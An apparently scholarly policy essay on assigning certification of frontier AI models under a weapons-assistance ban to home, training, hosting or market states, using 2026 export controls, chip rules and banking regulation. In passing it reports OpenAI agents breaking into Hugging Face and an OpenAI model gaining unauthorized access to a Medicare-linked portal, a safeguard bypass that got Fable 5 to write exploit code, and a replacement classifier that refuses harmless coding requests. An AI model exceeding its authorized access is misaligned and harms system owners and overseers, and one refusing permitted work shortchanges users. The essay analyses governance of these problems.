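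Anthropic later tested the claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It reports that every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the shutdown kept almost nothing from attackers. But this is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a strong interest in the outcome.

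Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on June 16. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company, without first consulting the public, that it now needs a license to export something. Until then, the government had used its export powers over AI almost entirely to control chips. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order nevertheless covered foreign nationals from every country, and that the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

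The harder legal problem is whether anyone exported anything. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"), but only if the technology is "released". Fable's users type questions and receive answers, but never see the trained parameters or the source code. The essay in Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls and has said that potential access alone does not count as a release.

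The government could have replied that access may eventually give away some of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein doubts that this is enough, because people can also work backward from a finished program to its source code, and the rules still don't treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. He suggests that some answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon, but that would support controls on those answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. He also mentions that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that many lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it.

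Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible on its face but objected that the government had no published standards for using such a power. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order by congratulating himself on having thrown the company out. These facts don't prove that politics caused the shutdown, but they show how difficult it would be for a foreign government to tell whether such an order came from a safety concern or a feud.

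On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. In more than 99 percent of cases, it blocks the method that Amazon reported, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised US officials earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing for joint research. DW reported that the Commerce Department's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, tied the decision to commitments from the company.

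One government's letter kept a model from customers worldwide for nearly three weeks. The letter's doubtful legal basis made little difference, because Anthropic complied within hours. A customer sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Foreign governments had no part in the process. If a weapons-assistance ban needs a state that can stop a dangerous release quickly, the US government can clearly stop releases by American companies that run their own models.

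A certifier must state in advance what a model has to withstand, which the government did not do in June. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the test results don't explain why the model had to be taken down. A certifier would have needed a rule for how serious a bypass must be before a model loses its certificate.

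Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. The bypass Amazon found would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. A government could adopt such a scale, though it would probably not want the companies to set the passing score.

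### The September request about British testers

After deciding in June who could use a model, the US government tried in September to decide who could test one first. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, asked that new models be withheld from the British institute. A senior official quoted by Stan said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models were shared with partners. There is some sense in this, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before the software's owners have had time to fix them.

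The timing made the request awkward. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days before the news came out. British testers could presumably use the public versions, but they would not have had the early access that lets an institute find a weakness before the public does. They could not use Mythos 5.1 at all, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organizations.

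The official also said that American policy had been to review models first "with every new frontier model". But British testers worked on Fable before its June launch, so either the Americans had finished first or the policy was looser than the official implied. The October reversal is also poorly documented. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer when Reuters asked about the Telegraph's report, according to The Straits Times.

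No one has identified any legal force behind the request, but Anthropic appears to have followed it. This suggests that a home state needs no law to control what evidence other states get. That control would matter a great deal under a home-state rule, because State D could accept State A's certificates more comfortably if its own experts could occasionally check one. A treaty would have to guarantee those experts the access they need, because otherwise State A could withdraw it just when State D had begun to have doubts.

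The episode is less useful for judging whether other governments should trust American verdicts, because Washington, though it wanted to go first, offered Britain no finding to rely on. Its stated reason for going first, that these were American companies, would also have been harder to apply to Google DeepMind, since Britain could have made much the same claim about the company's London managers.

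### BCCI: a bank with no effective home supervisor

Banking regulators learned from the Bank of Credit and Commerce International what can happen when a company's legal home and real home are in different countries. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the bank in 1972. Its holding company was registered in Luxembourg and owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Managers ran the group largely from London for most of its existence. In 1990 Abu Dhabi's government and ruling family took control of more than three quarters of the shares, and the head office moved there. By then the three tests had pointed to Luxembourg, London and Abu Dhabi.

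Luxembourg was legally responsible for the BCCI bank registered there, but its officials lacked the power to supervise the whole group because most of the business was elsewhere and the holding company was not itself a bank. The Bank of England was close to BCCI's managers but relied on Luxembourg as the home supervisor. Until 1987 the two main banks had different auditors, so neither firm saw the complete books. This let the managers hide losses and fictitious loans in whichever part of the group the person asking could not see.

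Supervisors from several countries began meeting in 1988 to compare what they knew about the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). This helped, but each still had authority over only its own part of the bank. In June 1991 the accountants Price Waterhouse gave the Bank of England a report describing massive fraud at BCCI, which operated in about 70 countries. On July 5 regulators in several countries closed BCCI's offices. Lord Justice Bingham, who investigated for the British government, reported in 1992 that the Bank of England had been reluctant to take over as the group's main supervisor, even though Luxembourg wanted it to do more.

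The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking regulators, already had an agreement that somebody should supervise each international bank as a whole. After BCCI collapsed, the Committee turned parts of that agreement into four minimum standards, published in July 1992. These standards can be adapted fairly easily to AI.

| What the 1992 standards require for banks | What a similar rule would mean for Tallis |
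|---|---|
| A capable home authority supervises the whole group | State A examines every subsidiary and every model, including those that only staff use |
| The home and host authorities both consent before a bank opens an office abroad | A and D both agree before Tallis opens a laboratory or launches its service in D |
| The home authority can get information from the bank's foreign offices | A's inspectors can obtain records from Tallis's operations in C, and C's secrecy laws don't prevent it |
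| A host authority that is not satisfied can impose restrictions or refuse entry | D can limit or exclude the model if it finds A's supervision inadequate |

The committee also allowed for companies like BCCI that were managed from outside the country where they were registered. If either authority thinks the location of a bank's management makes the usual division of responsibility unsuitable, the two should consult and agree explicitly on which takes the lead. If neither raises the issue, the usual division applies. This prevents each authority from assuming that the other is in charge, as the authorities in Luxembourg and London could with BCCI.

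The Basel standards are not binding law, so governments had to give them legal force. A US statute of 1991 already required the Federal Reserve to approve a foreign bank's new offices only if the bank's home authority supervised the whole bank. In 1995 the EU went further and required banks to have their head office in the same member state as their registered office. A weapons-assistance ban could copy the EU rule. If Tallis had to register wherever its senior managers work, two of the three tests for a home state would always identify the same state, and the certifier would be close to the people it needed to question.

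Making the home state responsible for certification does not ensure that its authority can do the work. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in 2008, it owed money to hundreds of thousands of British and Dutch savers who had used its online accounts. Iceland was clearly the bank's home supervisor under European rules, but Iceland's banks had grown to many times the size of its economy, and its regulator was too small to control them. A small state that became home to a frontier developer could likewise have a clear duty to certify the developer's models but nobody able to test them.

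The fourth Basel standard is meant to deal with such cases by letting the host state refuse. But State D can refuse sensibly only if it can judge State A's work. Banking supervisors can learn a good deal from another country's laws, staffing and inspection records. With AI models, State D would probably also have to repeat some of State A's tests occasionally, so it would need its own testers. A home-state rule with this safeguard would still spare Tallis most of the duplicate testing.

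## Certification where the model is trained or hosted

Some proposals tie oversight to where the computers are, because a developer can change its legal home with some paperwork but cannot move a large data center that way. For Tallis, that could mean State B, where it trained the model, or State C, where it runs the model for users. Training is a single project that may occupy a very large site for months before anyone outside the company sees the result. Hosting continues for as long as the model has users, often in several countries at once.

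### What officials can learn from a data center

During training, State B's inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with import records and read the electricity meter. A training run usually draws heavy, fairly steady power for weeks, while the load on servers that answer users rises and falls with the time of day. Power use has become a less reliable sign of training because developers now do part of it by having a model attempt many problems and reinforcing its successes, which looks much like ordinary use.

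Inspectors can also ask who rented the chips, although the answer may involve several companies. In guidance on its 2025 chip rule, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, recognized that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips and use them. BIS told the owner of the chips to apply for the special status that let trusted data centers import more chips. State B could also start with the chips' owner, which normally has a contract with the renter.

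*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests giving auditors continuous, anonymized reports on how the largest data centers use their chips. An auditor could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was busy but not what it was computing.

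That protects trade secrets, but it means the auditor cannot tell a model for designing proteins from one for writing advertisements. Nobody can tell a model's purpose by reading its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and Tallis can encrypt them anyway. The staff who test for dangerous abilities are in State A. State B could demand a copy of the model and test it, but any state with access could do that equally well.

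State C's inspectors face similar limits. They can see the servers, the rental contract and the volume of traffic, but they can read users' conversations only if somebody has kept them and the law permits it. They may not find all the safeguards, because a classifier like the one Anthropic added to Fable can run on different machines from the model, possibly in another country.

### The case for the training state

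Belfield bases the argument on the size of frontier training. Only about five to ten companies in the world do it, and they need enormous, expensive sites that are hard to hide. In 2024 Belfield projected that one training run in 2030 could require a data center drawing five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. A company trying to avoid State B's inspectors cannot easily find that much electricity elsewhere.

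The other reason to certify a model where it is trained or hosted is timing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that governments need to intervene during development as well as after release, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and a model can spread quickly once it exists. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so a certificate required only before sale would have come too late.

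But State B cannot certify a model that doesn't exist yet. Before training starts, it can examine Tallis's security, its testing plans and its estimate of what the model will be able to do. Belfield proposes risk assessments of this kind and thinks they could develop into advance approval, which some governments already require for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. That approval would license the training run, but someone would still have to test the finished model.

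By then State B may have lost its power over Tallis. Even a very large model fits on a few ordinary storage drives, and Tallis can send it abroad over the internet. State B could forbid the transfer until the model had passed State B's tests, but it would have to trust Tallis not to make a secret copy or control every connection out of the building.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

In August 2026, the Chinese magazine Caijing reported in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* that Chinese companies commonly train models in foreign data centers and run them for users at home. According to the article, this was mostly legal because American export rules dealt with chips crossing borders. A data center in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing, whose engineers could use them remotely. Renting was illegal if the customer was on an American blacklist or used a shell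 company to hide its identity.

Caijing reports that contracted data center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reports that American companies are also building in Malaysia.

Under a training-state rule, Malaysia would have to certify models for developers from both countries. It doesn't belong to the international network of AI institutes, so it would probably have to build much of the expertise from scratch. It would also be judging some of its largest investors, who could move their next training run to Thailand. If a Chinese developer trained in Johor but served its customers from Shanghai, Malaysian officials would have no contact with the model after training ended.

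Officials may also be unable to establish where a company trained its model. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of using restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Caijing reports that he named a cluster of GB300 chips in Thailand. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with this account. If Kratsios was right, Thailand was a training state for Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest models that anyone can download.

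Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished weights. In work published in November, Will DePue searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce those traces. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found that six models from Moonshot and three other Chinese companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. For Kimi K3, the lab confirmed the match on real chips. The method shows which type of chip created the starting weights. This is evidence, but not proof, that the same type was used for training.

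A Blackwell chip should leave the same traces in Bangkok as in Shanghai, so the evidence doesn't settle where Moonshot trained K3. It may have done so in China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. Because chips can be moved between data centers, a training-state rule would need a register of where the chips are, as well as a list of large data centers.

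### Split, refined and copied models

Suppose the treaty applies to any training run above 10^26 computing operations, and Tallis needs 1.2 × 10^26. Tallis divides the work equally among four countries. Each country hosts 3 × 10^25 operations, well under the limit, so none of them asks for a certificate.

Training across borders is possible, at least on a small scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with only 10 billion parameters, on computers spread over three continents. Frontier developers still have good reason to keep their chips close together, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Belfield accepts that advances in distributed training would make proposals based on large data centers much less attractive.

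A treaty could add up the computing at all connected sites. The American rule on remote access to chips, which took effect in November 2026, already does something similar. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance their workloads as one system. Four governments would then know that Tallis had crossed the limit, but they would still have to decide which of them should certify the model. The obvious choice is the country with the most computing, but it might have only slightly more than the country in second place.

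Certification is harder when a model is refined in a second country, because a little extra training can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3's final training run. In an early version of R1, the extra training raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 16 percent to 71 percent. DeepSeek did both stages itself, but a company could easily do the cheaper second stage abroad.

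Sometimes another company does the refining. In February 2025 the American firm Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Somebody could use similar methods to remove a model's refusals to discuss nerve agents, and the country that supervised the original training would not know.

If the state where most of the computing took place issues the certificate, it may certify a base model that differs greatly from the one people use. If the state where the last training took place issues it, Tallis can finish its models wherever inspectors are most lenient, at little cost. Requiring a new certificate after any training that could affect weapons-related abilities or safeguards would be safer, but this again bases the decision on what the model can do rather than on location.

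Copying by distillation is even harder to assign to a place. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had carried out large-scale training on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into Kimi K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the release dates allowed it. Fable was available for three days in June and again from July 1, and K3 came out in mid-July. That left little time to collect answers and train on them, although Moonshot could have used them in a late stage of training.

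If a company trains a model on answers copied from another company's model, inspectors at the data center would see nothing unusual. The best evidence is in the records of the company that made the original model, which may notice thousands of accounts asking similar questions. The copy also cannot inherit the original's certificate, because it may have learned how to find software flaws without learning when to refuse.

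### The case for the hosting state

State C can stop Tallis's servers even if Tallis objects, because officials who control the building can have its operator disconnect them. By contrast, the US government relied on Anthropic's compliance to take Fable offline in June 2026. The officials don't need to understand how the model works, so the hosting state is useful in an emergency if somebody else has already found the danger.

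However, the switch covers only the servers in State C. A large AI service usually keeps copies of its model in several regions, and software sends each request to a copy with spare capacity. If one region fails, the software directs new requests to the others within minutes or less. Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs models from Anthropic and other developers, already has an option that can send requests to data centers around the world. A customer in State D could ask two questions in a row and have them answered by servers in two different countries.

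So the hosting state may change from one question to the next. If every hosting state had to certify Tallis's model, the company would need a certificate from each country in its network, including some where it had put a few servers only to shorten delays. If one hosting state's certificate were enough, Tallis would choose the state where it was easiest to get. If State C refused a certificate, people in C could still use the model from servers abroad unless C blocked the connection, and C would then be acting as a market state.

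Tallis can reroute work only if its other servers have room for it. If State C hosts half of Tallis's servers and shuts them down, the remaining half cannot suddenly handle twice the work, and the service would slow down or turn customers away. A few states with most of the world's large data centers could seriously disrupt a dangerous service by acting together. They would need to agree in advance that an order in one country takes effect in all of them, with a quick way to challenge a mistaken order. Otherwise Tallis could restore the service by renting more chips in a country that had not acted.

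Downloaded weights defeat the switch more thoroughly, because every user with enough hardware can become a host. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chow. Compressed to four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Such a server is far too expensive for most households, but many companies, universities and criminal groups could afford to rent one. No inspector would notice one server among the thousands in a commercial data center.

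### Data embassies

Governments sometimes agree that the host country's officials may not enter a data center. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in Luxembourg, in a facility known as a data embassy, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. Estonia wanted its government to keep working even if an enemy occupied the country or destroyed its computers.

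Saudi Arabia has proposed using the idea much more widely. In April 2025 its communications regulator published for consultation a draft Global AI Hub Law that would create three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would have a data center for its own use under its own law. In an extended hub, a company would operate the data center under an agreement that also applied the foreign country's law. In a virtual hub, a commercial provider would store and process customers' content under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had designated.

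If State C passed such a law and Tallis ran its model from a hub governed by State A's law, a treaty that referred only to "the hosting state" could mean either country. The building would be in State C, but C might have promised to stay out of it. State A's law would apply inside, but A's police could not cut the power without C's help. The main argument for certification by the hosting state is that it can switch the model off, and that would no longer be clearly true of either country.

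The treaty should therefore define the hosting state by territory and bar that state from giving away its right to inspect and disconnect a model in weapons cases. State C already has a reason to keep that right, because its duty under the Chemical Weapons Convention covers all of its territory, and a separate agreement with State A cannot release it from its duty to the other parties. This would hardly affect Estonia's arrangement, because a government does not need to run a public AI service in the same room as its land registry.

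### Chip controls and cloud customer checks

Governments already regulate AI by the location of chips, though for purposes other than certification. The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It set national limits on many countries' imports of advanced chips. Under guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), chips shipped under an ordinary license counted against the limit of the country that hosted them. The rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also added a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models.

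The control on weights would have created something like the border check at the end of training. It also involved cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that if a customer trained a model on a cloud provider's machines and then exported it without a license, the provider could be helping the customer break the law. It advised providers to ask customers what they planned to do with their models.

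The rule was never really tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights. Two narrower rules now cover some of what it covered.

| US rule | What it controls | What decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced, now mostly rescinded) | Advanced chips and the weights of some closed models | Mainly the destination country |
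| Rule on H200-class chips, January 2026 | Sales to China of chips up to a set performance | The chip's performance, plus checks on the buyer and its remote users |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips in data centers anywhere | The headquarters of the data center's customers, with extra licenses for five countries |

The January 2026 rule lets BIS consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The seller must list remote users in China and seven other places, and users elsewhere whose parent companies are based in those places (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must check its customers' identities and limit the computing it rents out for training or running models. BIS still presumes it will refuse chips to a Chinese-owned company operating outside China, so a company that moves to Singapore still faces the restriction.

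Chinese companies could still rent chips that they could not buy. BIS (2026) said that the November rule should stop them from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers chips already abroad if someone later puts them to this use, even if their holder had no part in the original transaction.

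Chinese companies had expected the rule. A few days earlier, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that they were trying to rent more capacity outside China. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies are exempt from the licenses for those five countries if the exporters report their shipments. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported that by December 1 Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments.

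The threshold in the November rule is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H200 chips reach it. At 40 percent of their rated speed for 16-bit numbers, those chips would need roughly ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers far more than frontier training. Because the threshold is based only on computing power, the rule treats training and hosting alike and applies whether or not any model helps people make weapons.

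The two 2026 rules use location mainly to find out who is using the chips. The outcome usually depends on where the customer is headquartered, which is a home-state test. The United States can impose these conditions on a data center in Johor because the chips contain American technology, even if the model is not trained or hosted in the United States and no company involved is based there. A treaty that assigned certification to State B or State C would not remove this power, so the country that supplies the chips could still overrule the certifier by refusing to sell more.

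### Chips in return for oversight

Belfield proposes using access to advanced chips to persuade states to supervise AI. Each state would first regulate the training of frontier models on its territory. A proposed International AI Agency would then check whether the state's system met common standards. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states that passed could import the most advanced chips. Trager and colleagues also suggest withholding specialized hardware from countries whose oversight an international body has not certified.

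Enforcing this would require knowing where the chips go. Belfield's plan starts with a unique identity for every advanced chip and a central registry. Random audits would follow, and future chips might include features that help inspectors verify how the chips are used. The plan is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

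The bargain gives Malaysia a reason to pay for inspectors, which neither a training-state rule nor a hosting-state rule does alone. It also discourages Tallis from moving to a state with no oversight, since that state could not get the newest chips. But it works slowly, because chips already in the country would keep running for years. Smugglers can weaken it, as the Shanghai installation suggests, and so can Huawei, whose chips Washington cannot withhold.

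A country that supplies chips would also be harder to discipline than one that buys them. If the agency found American oversight inadequate, few countries could punish the United States by withholding chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, but both depend heavily on American goodwill. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades about a similar imbalance in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places far heavier inspection duties on them than on the five recognized nuclear powers.

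Buyers would need some assurance that good oversight would secure their supply. Singapore belongs to the same network of AI institutes as the United States, yet it was among the five countries that the November rule singled out. The United States was concerned about smuggling, which an AI institute isn't set up to catch. To make the bargain worthwhile for a country like Singapore, the agreement would have to state what the country must do about smuggling and dangerous models, and limit the supplier's right to refuse chips for any other reason.

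## Certification by the states where the model is sold

State D has customers of Tallis, but not its managers or computers. Under a market-state rule, Tallis could not offer the model in D until D had tested it and issued its own certificate. Every other market state could do the same. No law appears to require such a certificate for a general-purpose model yet, but several laws impose safety duties on foreign developers. Each has a trigger, meaning the fact that brings a developer under the law.

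### The trigger in the EU's AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* gives the current text). Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that access through an API, a connection that lets customers' software send requests to the model, is enough. Tallis would therefore come under the Act the day it opened its API to a customer in Lisbon, even if all its staff and servers were elsewhere.

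Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps copies for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A representative who believes the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative is within reach of EU courts but can't open Tallis's offices in State A to inspectors.

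Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, applies this duty to any model sold in the EU, regardless of where it was trained, so that no company gains an advantage by training under laxer laws. Recitals are not binding, and copyright law normally applies only to acts within its own territory. In Britain, Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it could not show that any of the training had happened there. A weapons-assistance ban could follow the recital's approach. State D could refuse any model trained on certain virology data without claiming authority over the data center in State B.

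The EU AI Act already deals with much of what a weapons-assistance ban would cover. Developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and of cyber offence, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover. But developers don't need the AI Office's approval before launching a model, and Article 2 excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

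### The triggers elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, applies to acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A foreign company must appoint a Korean representative if it has at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in global revenue, 10 billion won in Korean AI sales or a million daily users in Korea. The Act's scope is broad, but "users" does not include a Korean who falls ill because a stranger abroad used a model to make a pathogen.

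California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text does not require the developer to be in California or to sell anything there, though a court would still need some link between the company and the state. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the law works much like a home-state rule for them.

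New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. If Tallis's researchers used an unreleased model in a Manhattan office, the act would probably apply to it.

On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced planned legislation for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. The government has set no date for the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for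 Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

Which developers the bill covers will depend largely on what it means by "operating". The government was responding to an incident in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health system. An AI agent could break into that portal even if its developer had no customers or staff in Australia. If "operating" requires either, the bill would not cover such a developer.

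| Law | What triggers it | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable against model developers since August 2026) | Supplying a model on the EU market | Disputed |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | An effect on the Korean market or on users in Korea | Probably only if there is such an effect |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Training a frontier model; no territorial clause | Large developers must assess the risks |
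| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in New York | Covered if the use is in New York |
| Australia's plan (no bill yet) | Operating in Australia | Security duties would cover development |

### Why the market state should decide

The main argument for certification by the market state is that its people bear the risk. If Tallis's model helps a poisoner in State D, people there may die, and they had no vote in State A. A market-state rule lets D's government decide how much risk its people should accept, as most governments already do for medicines.

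The other, practical argument is that State D can act without a treaty or State A's help, because it controls access to a market Tallis wants. If D is the European Union, with about 450 million people, few developers could ignore it. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that an American address doesn't put a developer beyond the EU's reach. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation.

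State D may not need Tallis's consent, but Tallis's home government can retaliate. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. The EU's highest court had upheld the scheme, but China forbade its airlines to take part, the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to do the same, and the EU suspended the charge for most intercontinental flights.

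AI rules could meet similar resistance. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google about $1 billion in July 2026 under its rules for large digital platforms. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. Smaller markets would be even more vulnerable to such pressure.

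A market state also needs people who can judge a model. Before its new powers began, the AI Office had about 140 staff, including 40 who worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Most countries have far fewer specialists. If they all had to certify every model themselves, many would copy another government's verdict or approve models they hadn't properly tested.

### When one market's rules spread

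The rules of a large market can sometimes protect people outside it. A company that must meet strict European rules may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make a separate European version of its product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". She argues that it depends on a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't easily move elsewhere and a product that is hard to divide into versions.

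How easily Tallis could sell different versions in different countries depends on what State D requires. If D requires Tallis to remove certain virology data before training, a separate version for other countries would need another expensive training run, so Tallis would probably sell the cleaned model everywhere. A rule that Tallis must test the model before anyone uses it would probably also affect the model sold in every country, because the test results don't change from one country to the next.

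A classifier that blocks dangerous requests is different because Tallis can switch it on for customers in State D and leave it off for everyone else at almost no cost. Tallis may want to do this because such classifiers also refuse harmless requests, as Anthropic's new one for Fable does, and this annoys paying customers. The classifier may therefore be both the easiest safeguard for State D to demand and the least likely to spread to other states.

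Some early evidence suggests that the AI Act is influencing companies outside the EU. Amy Worley of the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group told Axios (*Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026) that the transparency notices the Act requires have already spread. The Act's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, is a better test of its influence, because notices are easy to copy while the code's safety commitments affect how developers build models. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that many of the issues most important to AI companies remain unclear, so it is too early to know which of the EU's rules they will adopt worldwide.

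Producers of ordinary goods often make different versions for different markets instead. The EU bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which American farmers may use, so some American farmers raise hormone-free cattle for export to Europe. A software company can also offer different versions by country, checking where a customer connects from or which country issued the credit card.

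A company may also stay out of a market, at least for a while. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy information and age checks. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July. Delay makes sense when a company doesn't yet know what a regulator will accept, and a small market may never be worth the trouble of entering.

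### Models used only inside the company

A sale is a poor trigger for legal duties because it leaves out models that a company uses only internally. One such model, an OpenAI research model, had "the broadest confirmed role" in the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to the company's technical report (cited in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

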